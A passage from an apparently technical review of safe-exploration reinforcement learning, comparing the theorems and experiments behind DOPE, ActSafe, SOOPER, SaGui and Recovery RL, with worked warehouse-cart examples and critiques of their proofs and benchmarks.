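Wendl and colleagues also derive weights that are large enough for their proofs. The one for pessimism is

$$\lambda_{\text{pessimism}}=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{k})\,\beta}{\tau}.$$

Here $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost of one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $k$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ multiplies the model's error bars, and $\tau$ is the size of the random noise in each step. The weight multiplies the model's uncertainty about the next state.

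Each factor in the weight reflects how much harm a small error could do. The weight grows with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which measures the effective length of the future, because an error at one step can leave the agent in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. It also grows with the maximum cost, because the proof has to cover the case where every later step incurs that cost. The weight is divided by the noise because an error much smaller than the noise hardly changes the probabilities of the next states.

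For a robot with $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $k=4$, $\beta=2$ and $\tau=0.1$, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would add 5.94 to the estimated cost, far more than the cart's budget of 0.10. To keep that addition below 0.10, the model's estimate of the next state would have to be about 6,000 times more precise than one noisy measurement. Reaching that precision by repeating the same measurement would take about 35 million repetitions.

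The bonus weights are even larger. The part of the bonus that rewards enlarging the safe set contains roughly the cube of the pessimism weight, which is about 200 billion here, before counting several other factors. As in the cart example, more pessimism requires a larger bonus. But with a bonus of that size, the task reward would have almost no influence until the agent knew its environment extremely well.

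The formulas are conservative because they have to work in every environment that meets the proof's assumptions, including the worst one. The weights they give are sufficient, but much smaller ones may work just as well in a particular task, since in most environments an error at one step does not lead to the highest cost at every later step.

Designers therefore tune the weights by experiment. However, the proof doesn't cover an agent with a smaller pessimism weight, so the evidence for its safety comes from test runs. Designers can discover that the weight is too small only by letting the agent exceed its budget, which is safe only in a simulator or another setting where violations have minor consequences.

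## What can be proved about safety and learning

Most theorems about safe exploration have the same form. Under certain assumptions about the environment, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs while it learns has an expected cost of at most $d$. This probability covers all the episodes together. With $\delta=0.05$, there is up to a 5% chance that the agent's model is too inaccurate for the guarantee to hold, and in that case the expected cost could exceed $d$ in any episode.

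### Four assumptions

The same four assumptions appear in most of the proofs.

| Assumption | What it contributes | A cart for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting policy | Something to do before there is any data, and often a way out later | Nobody knows a safe route |
| Calibrated uncertainty | The true environment is among the plausible ones, so the worst-case cost is a true upper limit | All five networks miss the wet floor |
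| Smooth dynamics | Data about one action limits what similar actions can do | A patch of oil changes the grip abruptly |
| Resets between episodes | Each episode begins where the safe policy is known to work | The cart breaks down in an aisle and nobody fetches it |

The smoothness assumptions require numerical bounds. Both Wendl et al. and As et al. assume that the designer knows how fast the next state and the cost can change, and how complex the dynamics can be. If the designer sets these bounds too low, the error bars will be too narrow, and the mistake may not show up in the data until something goes wrong.

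When there are only a few states and actions, the agent can learn without a smoothness assumption, because it can try each action in each state many times and count the outcomes.

### Counting in small problems

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, prove a result of this kind. Their agent knows a baseline policy and its expected cost $d_0$, which must be strictly below the budget. It estimates rewards, costs and the probabilities of next states from its counts, then adjusts the estimates:

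$$\bar c=\hat c+\beta+T\,b,\qquad \bar r=\hat r+\frac{T}{d-d_0}\,(3\beta+T\,b).$$

Here $\hat c$ and $\hat r$ are the average cost and reward observed for an action in a state, $\beta$ is the error bar on those averages, and $b$ is the error bar on the next-state probabilities. Both error bars shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tries. The factor $T$, the number of steps in an episode, appears because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect every later step.

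The agent picks the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted cost is within the budget. It is also optimistic in a second way, because it judges each policy by the most favorable model that fits the data. This seems dangerous, since a policy could look safe only because the model is too kind. The proof shows that the penalty $Tb$ is large enough to cover the difference:

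$$\text{true cost}\;\le\;\text{cost in the chosen model}+\text{total of }T\,b\;\le\;d .$$

For a cart with 20 steps per trip and a margin $d-d_0$ of 0.08, the bonus for uncertainty about next states is 250 times the matching penalty. Only the penalty counts towards the budget, so it still determines whether the cart may use a policy.

At first the error bars are so wide that no policy may pass the test. The agent therefore runs the baseline alone for the first $N_0$ episodes, until the error bars on the baseline itself fit within its margin. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

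$$N_0\approx\frac{S^2A\,T^4}{(d-d_0)^2},\qquad R(N)\lesssim\frac{S\,T^3\sqrt{A\,N}}{d-d_0},$$

where $R(N)$ is the regret over $N$ episodes. Halving the margin doubles the bound on regret and quadruples the time spent on the baseline. A baseline that uses up the whole budget leaves no room to explore.

The first formula gives about 4,000 episodes for the smallest problem Bura and colleagues simulated, with three states and two actions. For a warehouse with 100 states, four actions, trips of 20 steps and a margin of 0.08, it gives a trillion trips by the long route. The guarantee holds, but as it stands it is practical only for very small problems.

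The earlier algorithm OptPess-LP was optimistic only about reward. In simulation, it avoided unfamiliar actions so strongly that it kept choosing the baseline, and its regret grew linearly for a long time. DOPE's double optimism let it stop choosing the baseline much sooner, and neither algorithm exceeded the budget.

### Exploring without a task reward

In reward-free reinforcement learning, an agent explores its environment before it is given a task. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) study how much more data the agent needs if it must stay safe while exploring. They assume a known safe baseline policy. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithms never violate the safety constraint, and that the algorithms need at most a constant factor more data than the best unconstrained methods. The proofs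 cover problems with few states and larger problems with a simple hidden structure.

A simple calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose a collision ends the trip, so no trip can cost more than 1. The cart takes the long route on 92% of its trips and acts arbitrarily on the other 8%. Its expected cost is at most $0.92\times0.02+0.08\times1=0.098$, which is within the budget of 0.10. Because it collects exploratory data on only about one trip in twelve, it needs about twelve times as many trips as a cart with no budget. That factor does not depend on how accurate the final model has to be. The algorithms of Huang and colleagues are more careful than this, but they can also use the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget.

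The calculation also shows that a limit on expected cost allows this cart to drive with any degree of recklessness on 8% of its trips.

### Never much worse than known behavior

A different kind of theorem limits lost reward. In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) let an optimistic exploring policy act, but override it when necessary to ensure that, with high probability, no episode's reward falls short of a conservative policy's by more than a fixed allowance. The algorithm estimates the conservative policy from all the data so far and chooses when in an episode to explore, because an agent that always used up its allowance in the first few steps would learn little about the later ones. They also prove a bound on regret for problems with few states.

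Suppose the cart's return on each trip may be at most 1 lower than on the long route. It may then explore the shortcut for a return of 5 instead of the long route's 6. It may also speed through a crowded shortcut for a return of 10, because the guarantee doesn't restrict collisions. The method protects people only if the reward includes the harm to them, and the designer then has to decide how much that harm lowers the reward. The guarantee suits tasks where the reward measures what matters, such as a patient's health. Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated treatment of sepsis and HIV.

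### ActSafe's theorem

The agent cannot count visits to each state-action pair when states and actions are continuous, so the proofs rely on smoothness assumptions. ActSafe enlarges a set of policies it can show to be safe, and its theorem has two parts.

The first part covers safety. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the true expected cost of policy $\pi$. ActSafe admits $\pi$ only if the set already contains a policy $\pi'$ for which the first inequality below holds:

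$$d\;\ge\;P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\;\ge\;J_c(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\;\ge\;J_c(\pi).$$

Here $P_n$ is again the worst-case cost, and $D$ is the upper limit on the extra cost of switching policies. The second inequality follows from calibration and the third from smoothness. The first policies in the set are safe by assumption, and this argument shows that every later one is too, so every episode is within the budget.

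The second part covers reward. After $n^*$ episodes, ActSafe can pick a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the "reachable" set. This set contains the policies that $H$ rounds of expansion would admit if the agent knew every cost to within $\varepsilon$. The number of episodes must satisfy

$$\frac{n^*}{\Gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

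The information gain $\Gamma_n$ is the most that can be learned about the dynamics from $n$ episodes of data, and $\beta_n$ again multiplies the error bars. The argument relies on ActSafe always running the most uncertain policy in the safe set. It learns a lot whenever that policy is very uncertain, but smooth dynamics limit how much there is to learn, so the uncertainty of every policy in the set has to shrink. Once the costs predicted by all the plausible models are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the set expands, and the same argument applies to the larger set.

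Each expansion can be tiny. Suppose episodes last 20 steps, the maximum cost is 1 per step, the noise is 0.1, and costs and next states change by at most 1 per unit of action. To keep $D$ below a margin of 0.08, no action can change by more than about 0.00002. If the margin stayed the same, moving every action by 1 would take about 50,000 expansions. The bound on $n^*$ grows with each expansion, and also grows at least 64-fold when the episode length doubles.

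Safe exploration can never reach some good policies. Suppose forklifts cross the middle of the shortcut, so stopping there is dangerous but driving straight through is safe. A cart that extends its visits metre by metre can't extend them any further once it reaches the forklifts, so it never tries driving straight through. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares ActSafe only with policies that small safe steps can reach.

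### SOOPER's safety theorem

SOOPER lets the exploring policy act while the cost so far plus a pessimistic cost of getting out is below the budget. Wendl and colleagues prove two theorems about it, the first on safety. Their version discounts later costs, but the steps are easier to follow without discounting:

1. If the uncertainty is calibrated and the pessimism weight is large enough, the pessimistic estimate is at least the true expected cost. So if the exploring policy's action passes the test at step $t$, then
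$$c_1+\dots+c_t+\mathbb E\big[V_{\text{safe}}(s_{t+1})\big]<d,$$
where $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the true future cost of the safe policy.
2. If the safe policy takes over at the next step, the expected total cost, as judged at step $t$, is therefore below $d$.
3. If the first action fails the test, the safe policy drives the whole trip, which is within the budget by assumption.
4. If the safe policy never takes over, the cost so far never rises above the budget.

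Wendl and colleagues conclude from these steps that the expected cost of every episode is at most $d$, but this does not follow when chance decides whether the safe policy takes over. The cart in the earlier example faced a 1% risk of a collision at every metre and passed the test each time, yet its expected cost over twenty metres was about 0.18.

The cart stops only after an unlucky outcome, and after a lucky one it goes on to take another risk. Step 2 averages over both outcomes as though the cart would stop after either.

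The steps do support a weaker bound. Let $J$ be the most that one unlucky step can raise the safe policy's future cost above its predicted average. At any takeover after the first step, the cost so far plus the safe policy's future cost is below $d+J$. For a cart with a fixed starting point, the expected cost of the episode is therefore at most $d+J$. If the budget is 25 unsafe steps and an unlucky skid adds three, the limit is 28, which is close to the theorem's bound. If the budget is 0.10 and a single collision costs 1, $J$ is more than 0.9 and the bound is useless. SOOPER's rule therefore works better for harm that builds up in small amounts than for rare accidents.

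A stricter rule could close the gap by counting each risk against the budget when the cart accepts it, whether or not harm follows. The extra risks add up as they do in SAILR, so if the running sum stays within the budget on every trip, the expected cost does too. In the example, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.02 and each metre adds about 0.01, so the cart would have to turn back after eight metres.

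ActSafe does not have this problem, because it checks the expected cost of a complete policy before the episode begins.

### Why takeovers become rarer

The second theorem shows that SOOPER's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. SOOPER can lose reward either because the safe policy takes over when the best policy would have been safe, or because the exploring policy plans badly with a wrong model. The proof bounds both losses by the model's uncertainty.

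For the first loss, imagine running the best policy under SOOPER's rule. Let $m$ be its margin, the smallest amount by which its true cost so far plus the true cost of getting out stays below the budget. The rule overrules this policy only if the pessimism added to the estimate is at least $m$. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has a small average cannot often be large, so

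$$P(\text{takeover})\le\frac{\text{average pessimism}}{m}.$$

If the margin is 0.05 and the average pessimism has fallen to 0.005, the rule overrides the best policy at most 10% of the time at that step.

In the cart example, the shortcut has a margin of 0.05, and three short visits were enough to reduce σ to that level. If the true cost were 0.09, the margin would be 0.01 and the cart would need 99 visits. The closer the best policy's cost is to the budget, the longer the agent takes to recognize that the policy is safe.

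The exploration bonus links these losses to learning. With the large bonus that the proof prescribes, the loss in an episode is at most a constant times the uncertainty that the agent meets in that episode. An episode that loses a lot of reward must therefore also teach the agent a lot. Since the total left to learn grows slowly, so does the total loss:

$$R(N)\le\text{constant}\times\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N ,$$

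where $\Gamma$ is the information gain from about $N\log N$ steps. The bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$, which requires very smooth dynamics.

This result assumes that the safe policy adds bell-shaped randomness to its actions, so that it has some chance of trying anything in the permitted range. The proof needs this assumption because when the rule blocks an action, the agent does not see what the action would have done. The constant in the bound contains the factor $e^{D^2/(2s^2)}$, where $D$ is the width of the range of actions and $s$ is the spread of the randomness. For steering between −1 and 1, the factor is about 3,000 with a spread of 0.5 and about $10^{87}$ with a spread of 0.1. The bound is therefore of no practical use when the safe policy steers precisely, although SOOPER may still learn quickly.

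The other condition is that the margin must be positive after every possible history. A policy can fail this condition and still meet the budget on average. Suppose the scrape on the way to the fork has a cost of 0.06 instead of 0.04 and happens on one trip in ten. After a scrape, the sum is 0.11 even with no uncertainty left, so the cart takes the long route and loses a return of 4, although always taking the shortcut would meet the budget on average. The cart therefore loses an average of 0.4 per trip, however much data it collects.

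The safe policy also limits which policies SOOPER can reach. If the safe policy has a higher future cost than the best policy in some states, the rule may block the best policy there forever. Wendl and colleagues note that SOOPER then converges to the best policy it can reach safely with that safe policy.

### Losses during learning

ActSafe's theorem bounds the shortfall of the final policy, while SOOPER's bounds the total shortfall over all episodes. Suppose the best return per trip is 10, and a cart makes 200 surveying trips before taking the shortcut on every later trip. The surveying trips lose 1,000 in total reward if each returns 5, and 2,000 if each returns nothing. SOOPER's bound includes this loss, but ActSafe's does not because it covers only the final policy.

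A bound on total regret also limits the average shortfall of the agent's policies. If an operator picks one of the $N$ policies at random, that policy's expected shortfall is $R(N)/N$. When regret grows like $\sqrt N$, this average falls by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in episodes. A good final policy does not imply low total regret, because the agent may have performed poorly for any number of episodes before reaching it.

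How much this matters depends on the job. A week of poor performance at the start is acceptable for a machine that is calibrated once and then runs for years, but not for a delivery cart that has to be worth running from the first day.

### An agent that tries everything

The theorems so far guarantee good performance only in environments that meet their assumptions. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) studied the much more ambitious goal of asymptotic optimality, which means eventually performing as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. They proved that, under one assumption about the real environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

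To see why, imagine a red button that has done nothing good so far. Whatever the agent has observed, some computable environment is consistent with those observations and has pressing the button now lead to a great reward. An agent that stopped pressing the button would miss that reward, so it has to keep trying the button forever, along with everything else. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, endless attempts make destruction certain. The agent can avoid this only by losing the ability to make such attempts, which is what incapacitation means here.

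The assumption is that the real environment contains no "heaven", a situation in which the agent can expect close to the maximum possible reward from then on. An agent in heaven could stop exploring, because it could do no better in any other environment. The assumption is mild for real machines, which rarely have everything they could be rewarded for.

Useful exploration does not have to be this thorough. Smoothness lets an agent judge the button from similar buttons, and rules out environments where one particular action yields a great reward but nearby actions give no sign of it. ActSafe and SOOPER also have a weaker goal, since they are measured only against policies within the budget. Cohen and colleagues themselves propose an agent that aims only to match a mentor. All these agents may permanently miss a better policy because they do not have to try everything.

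Limiting expected cost does not guarantee that a machine will survive. If a collision wrecks the only cart, a 10% risk of collision on every trip leaves it a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 trips. The theorems do not cover this case because they assume that every episode starts afresh. When harm is permanent, the designer has to budget risk over the machine's whole life, so the risk per trip has to shrink as the number of trips grows.

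### What neural networks leave out

Programs for small problems can follow the theory closely. Bura and colleagues, for example, solve each planning problem with linear programming, a standard method that finds the best solution directly. Programs that use neural networks do not meet several of the theory's assumptions.

**Calibration.** An ensemble's error bars can be far too narrow, and designers tune the pessimism weights instead of using the values the proofs require.

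**Exact planning.** The theorems assume that the agent finds the best policy for its planning problem, but SOOPER makes a fixed number of training updates in each round, so its exploring policy may be far from the best. This threatens the regret bound more than safety, because the switching rule still checks each action. In ActSafe, a planning error can be unsafe because nothing checks the policy again once the episode starts. Even ActSafe's Gaussian-process version approximates the worst case by simulating a limited number of paths and taking the one with the highest cost. In the pendulum test, this version incurred no costs, while a version without pessimism did.

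The proofs assume that the agent observes everything that affects what happens next. A camera does not show how slippery the floor is or what is behind a shelf. The image-based version of ActSafe therefore has to infer a hidden state, and the proofs do not cover mistakes in that inference.

SOOPER's experiments start from policies trained to be safe, which meets the theory's assumption of a safe start if those policies are in fact safe. ActSafe's theorem cannot cover the supervised warm-up used in the method's image-based version.

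Even with perfect networks, SOOPER's theorem would limit only discounted cost, whereas Wendl and colleagues report undiscounted cost in their experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 300 adds only about 5% as much to discounted cost as one at the start. A policy could satisfy the theorem's limit and still have many accidents late in a long episode, so the undiscounted results test a stricter requirement than the one proved.

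## Do the combined methods beat safe or exploratory policies alone?

The proofs do not cover the neural-network versions of these methods, so the evidence for those versions has to come from experiments. Each of the two simpler alternatives is hard to beat in one respect. A cart that always takes the long route stays within its budget without learning anything, while one that ignores the budget may find the shortcut on its first trip. A combined method justifies its added complexity only if it gets more reward than the safe policy and does much less harm than unrestricted exploration.

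### What a fair test needs

A direct test would run three agents on the same task: one that follows the safe policy throughout, one that explores with no limit on cost, and one that combines the two. All three would start with the same prior data, and the experimenters would record reward and cost in every episode.

Counting safety violations from the first episode matters because an agent can cause many accidents before it learns a safe policy. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) compares a new method with an earlier one on a map of Martian terrain and counts violations separately during and after exploration. The earlier method broke the safety limit once during exploration, and the new method never did. Neither broke it afterward, so counting only the violations after exploration would have shown no difference between them.

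Measuring safety in separate evaluation episodes can also miss harm. *CAPSULE* (2026) uses ten such episodes after each training update. Its method had the fewest violations of any tested on a simulated hopping robot, but this count excludes violations that occur while the agent collects training data, when many algorithms add randomness to its actions.

*SEVI* (2026) compares versions of a method on a robot that plugs in a USB connector, holding some parts fixed to find out which of the others make a difference. All versions learn the task with the same algorithm, and those with a recovery policy use the same one, trained on 200 recorded recoveries. Any difference in results between the versions with a recovery policy must come from the critic, the switching rule or chance.

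No one has run the full three-agent test on any of the four best-documented methods. The table shows the tests their designers ran. SaGui, short for "safe guide", is Yang and colleagues' method.

| Method | Safe policy alone? | Exploration with no cost limit? | Harm left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | No | Yes | Violations in the recorded data |
| SaGui | Partly: in one version the guide collects all the data | No | Training of the guide |
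| ActSafe | No | Yes | Warm-up, in tasks with camera images |
| SOOPER | Yes | No | Training of the safe policy |

### The usual tasks and their budgets

Most of these experiments use Safety Gym. In its standard navigation task, a robot earns reward for getting closer to a goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. Besides the hazard zones, the task includes loose objects called vases, and the robot incurs a cost if it bumps into them or makes them move fast. The positions change every episode.

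The other common source is the Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) suite, which adds safety limits and altered physics to simulated control tasks. Besides the pole swing-up task, it includes a two-legged walker that must limit its joint speeds and a humanoid that must keep its joints within certain angles.

As and colleagues set generous cost budgets. They allow a total cost of 25 in a Safety Gym episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot can spend 2.5% of its time in a hazard zone and still count as safe. In the pole task, they allow 100 per 1,000 steps. Results under such budgets are weak evidence of how well a method prevents a collision that must almost never happen, such as one involving the warehouse cart.

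### Against exploration with no limit

In the cleanest comparison, As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes, the version closest to the theory, against two alternatives: OPAX, an earlier method that seeks uncertainty without a safety limit, and a version of ActSafe that relied on its average model. Each agent explored a simulated pendulum for ten episodes without a task reward, then used what it had learned to swing the pendulum upright. The pendulum incurred a cost whenever it moved too fast, and the cost budget was zero.

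ActSafe, the combined method, was the only one of the three methods that incurred no cost while exploring. It also earned less reward than the other two in the swing-up task, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

The result was different in a harder task, where an agent that saw only camera images had to swing up a pole on a cart. It earned reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the center of the track. ActSafe learned the task after a million steps of exploration. OPAX had not explored enough after that many steps, though it found an optimal policy after 1.25 million. OPAX broke the safety limit in both runs.

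ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller region to explore, according to As and colleagues. This advantage depends on where the reward is. Here, the safety limit kept the cart near the center, where it could also earn reward. If the best states had been near the edge of the permitted region or beyond it, the same limit would have slowed the agent down or kept it from reaching them.

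ActSafe and OPAX also steered a simulated humanoid through a field of poles, using a walking policy that came with the benchmark. ActSafe had a much lower cost, which counted both hitting poles and falling, and its reward was competitive.

In the block-lifting task, the version of Recovery RL that planned ahead with a learned model succeeded more often and had fewer violations than every other method Thananjeyan and colleagues tried, including an agent that ignored safety. One reason is that a violation ends the episode, so an agent that keeps toppling blocks at the start never gets to practice lifting. On the pendulum, exceeding the speed limit did not end the episode, so violations did not cut OPAX's practice short.

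Whether safety must reduce reward also depends on whether the best policy is safe. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a different kind of safe learner with an agent that ignores the constraints, and finds that the best policy is safe in some tasks and unsafe in others. A safe learner can catch up with an unrestricted one, given enough time, if the best policy is safe. If it is unsafe, any method that respects the limit must earn less reward, so a lower reward doesn't indicate a fault in the method. The safe learner in this test stayed safe throughout training and ended with similar performance.

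### Against caution without directed exploration

A cautious agent could also skip the search for uncertainty and pursue the task reward within its budget. To test whether the search helps, As and colleagues made the reward sparse in three Safety Gym tasks. In the button task, for example, the robot normally earns reward for any progress towards the button, but in the sparse version it earns nothing until it is almost touching the button.

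ActSafe did much better in all three tasks than a greedy learner that collected data only by pursuing the sparse reward. Like the warehouse cart without an exploration bonus, the greedy learner had no incentive to visit places where it predicted no reward. ActSafe exceeded its budget once, in the goal-reaching task.

In the pole task with sparse reward, As and colleagues compared four ways of collecting data.

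| How the agent explores | Result |
|---|---|
| Random actions | Did not learn a good enough model, and began with an unsafe policy |
| Pursues the task reward | No useful policy |
| Pursues the task reward plus a bonus for uncertainty | A useful policy |
| Pursues uncertainty alone, then the task reward (ActSafe) | The best policy |

The last two rows compare exploring in a separate stage, as ActSafe does, with adding a bonus to the task reward from the start, as SOOPER does. In this task, the separate stage led to a better final policy. But the comparison does not measure the reward lost during learning, which is the main concern of Wendl and colleagues, and the result for the bonus may depend on its size. The SOOPER experiments do not include ActSafe, so a direct comparison of the two methods is still missing.

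Directed exploration seems to matter less when the reward is not sparse. As and colleagues compared ActSafe with three earlier safe methods on ordinary Safety Gym tasks with camera images, running it ten times per task. One of these methods, LAMBDA, from the same group, learns a model of the environment but does not seek data to enlarge its safe set. It earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but incurred a much higher cost. LAMBDA also had higher reward and much higher cost with a four-legged robot, where the gap in reward was somewhat larger.

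ActSafe's low cost in these tasks probably comes more from how it enforces the budget than from how it explores. When As and colleagues replaced its barrier algorithm with the multiplier method that LAMBDA uses, ActSafe no longer stayed within the budget throughout training.

These results all come after a 200-episode supervised warm-up. Every method had the same warm-up, so it gave ActSafe no advantage, but "safe during learning" here means safe from episode 201. The usual cost budget would have allowed a total of 5,000 over the first 200 episodes, but that limit was not enforced.

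As and colleagues also replaced the warm-up with 300,000 steps in a simulator, then changed the robot's motor strength and the floor's damping. ActSafe could move to the changed environment safely. Without its pessimism and barrier algorithm, it sometimes exceeded the budget there, but pessimism sometimes lowered its reward.

The Martian terrain experiment gives some further support for enlarging the safe set. The new method certified 1,979 states as safe, and its final policy had a mean reward of 0.981. The earlier method certified 674 states and reached 0.567. The methods also differ in other ways, so the larger safe set may not explain all of the difference in reward.

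Extremely cautious policies do badly in other tests as well. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), CPQ had the fewest violations of any method but did not earn an acceptable reward.

### Against the safe policy alone

SOOPER starts from its safe policy, so each of its learning curves shows how much it gains over that policy. Wendl and colleagues trained safe policies in simulators, then changed the length of the pole, the strength of the motors or the friction before letting SOOPER continue. For a simulated race car, they trained the safe policy on a simple model that left out the forces between the tires and the ground, then switched to a model that included them.

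In five tasks (three from RWRL, one from Safety Gym, and the race car), SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training and ended with a nearly optimal reward. It did the same in a version of the pole task where it received only small grayscale images. The safe policies left plenty of room for improvement because training had made them cautious about physics they might encounter. SOOPER would gain less over a safe policy that was already nearly optimal.

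Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER only five times per task, so the evidence that it stays safe is limited. If all five runs on a task stay within the budget, we can rule out only failure rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. Pooling the 25 runs across the five tasks lowers that bound to 11%, provided that the tasks are equally hard.

The cost of each policy is also an average over 128 simulated episodes. Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot incurs a cost of 10 in each of 127 episodes, then spends all 1,000 steps of the last one in a hazard zone. The average cost is 17.7, well within the budget.

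Yang and colleagues came closest to running all three agents in their SaGui experiments, where they changed only the policy that collected the data. The table shows the results, which come only from the easiest of the three Safety Gym tasks.

| Who collects the data | Cost during training | What the exploring policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| The guide | Within the budget | Not an optimal policy that is also safe |
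| The exploring policy | Over the budget early on | A safe policy about as good as with both |
| Both, with a switch after the first cost | Within the budget | A safe policy that performs well |

Only the combination did well in both columns. The test differs slightly from the one described earlier. The outcome in the first row is what another policy could learn from the guide's data, because the guide had no information about the goal and could not have done the task itself. In the second row, the exploring policy still received a reward for imitating the guide, so it did not explore entirely alone.

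### Against other safe learning methods

Most people who want to improve a safe policy would not leave it unchanged or let it explore without limit. They would continue training it with a standard algorithm for constrained problems. Wendl and colleagues therefore compared SOOPER with three alternatives:

- SAILR, which also switches to a safe policy
- CRPO, which updates the policy to raise reward when its estimated cost is within the budget and to lower cost when it is not
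- a primal-dual method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier.

The other methods all started from the same safe policy as SOOPER. For each task, Wendl and colleagues report the highest cost at any point in training and the final gain in reward. The highest cost is a demanding measure of safety because a single bad stretch is enough to fail. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget in all five tasks. In tasks where other methods also stayed within it, SOOPER gained at least about as much reward. SOOPER also did better than the others when all the methods started from a policy trained on recorded data.

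*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a different group, found the same weakness in primal-dual training. The agent broke its constraints substantially whether the multiplier started at 0 or at 4. The paper's own method, RL-SGF, stayed safe during training, as did Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). RL-SGF has no second policy to take over. It estimates cost from a batch of episodes before each update. With 400 episodes per batch it had no violations, and with ten, violations stayed below 0.4%.

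CPO did worse in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who compared SaGui with methods that learn from scratch. CPO and a version of SaGui's learning algorithm without the guide both exceeded the budget early in training. Both became safe in the two easier tasks, but neither did in the hardest, where every object moved between episodes. SaGui stayed within the budget throughout training in all three tasks. The guide probably kept it there, since one of the agents that failed used the same basic algorithm.

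Yang and colleagues also tried using a safe policy only as a starting point. They trained both algorithms on the guide's reward for moving around, then switched them to the real task. This mostly failed to make them safer and sometimes made them worse, although CPO improved a lot in the easiest task. This result seems to conflict with SOOPER's, where starting from a trained policy helped greatly. The results probably differ because SOOPER's starting policies had learned nearly the same task, whereas these had learned to collect a different reward and had to unlearn that behavior.

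SaGui's results cover only the real task. Yang and colleagues exclude the guide's training, arguing that it becomes negligible per task if many tasks share one guide. That is reasonable for a robot that will have many jobs, but for a single job the guide's training should be counted.

### Recovery RL's ratio

Thananjeyan and colleagues summarized safety and success in one number:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{successes so far}+1}{\text{violations so far}+1}.$$

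On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. The comparison covered five earlier safe methods and an unconstrained agent, with ten runs each. In the two tasks with blocks, only the version of Recovery RL that planned ahead had a clear lead.

Agents that behave very differently can get the same value on this score. An agent with 9 successes and no violations scores 10, and so does an agent with 99 successes and 9 violations. An agent that never does anything scores 1, the same as one with equal numbers of successes and violations. When violations are rare, a single one can halve the score.

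The separate counts are more informative and mostly support the claim. Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every simulated task. It also succeeded about as often as the best alternative, or more often, in every task except the one with a moving obstacle. Wherever another method had fewer violations, Recovery RL had more successes than that method.

However, the counts exclude violations in the recorded data that the agents trained on first. Violations occurred in 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps for block lifting and 3,466 of 20,000 for a maze that the robot saw through a camera. All the methods with a safety critic used the same recordings, so the comparison among them is fair. The unconstrained agent did not use the recordings, so if those violations would have done damage, they should be added to Recovery RL's total when comparing the two.

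Thananjeyan and colleagues also tuned every method, including their own, to get the best score on each task. This is good practice in a simulator, but on a real machine, testing each setting would cause more violations. A method that needs less tuning therefore has an advantage that the score does not reflect. Recovery RL probably has this advantage over the penalty methods, which were more sensitive to their settings.

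The score also doesn't measure how often the recovery policy works once it takes over. *SafeExplorer* (2026) measured this by replaying the recovery policy from every state where it had first taken control. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the recovery policy avoided a failure 91.3% of the time when the training method steered the main policy towards places where recovery tends to work. Without that steering, the same recovery policy succeeded 70.4% of the time. On two other robots, where the recovery policy was reliable, the steering made almost no difference. These figures come from one training run per robot and version. They suggest that a weak recovery policy can be good enough if the main policy learns where to rely on it.

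### Trials on real robots

Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked its position. SOOPER's safe policy came from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the safe policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. Five repetitions gave similar results, as did five more that started from a policy trained on recorded driving.

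This is good evidence that SOOPER can improve on a safe policy outside a simulator. The car trials compare SOOPER only with its own starting policy, so they don't show whether it is better than SAILR or CRPO on real machines. The car could also have bumped tires gently and stayed within the budget, because this task's cost function assigns a lower cost to hitting a tire at lower speed.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with a delicate and expensive arm. The robot had to use camera images to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and one that used a Lagrange multiplier. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method, with more successes and fewer violations. The unconstrained agent never made progress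 from the harder of the two starting positions.

Each method had only three runs. Recovery RL did better than the alternatives even though its critic missed the danger before each of its violations, so a critic can be useful without catching every danger. In a second task on the same robot, the obstacle was an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, and Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the other two agents.

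### Tests by other researchers

In all the experiments with ActSafe, SOOPER, SaGui and Recovery RL described so far, the designers of each method also chose the tasks and ran the competing methods. This can bias the results even without any unfairness, because people know how to get the best performance out of their own method and tend to choose the kinds of tasks it was designed for.

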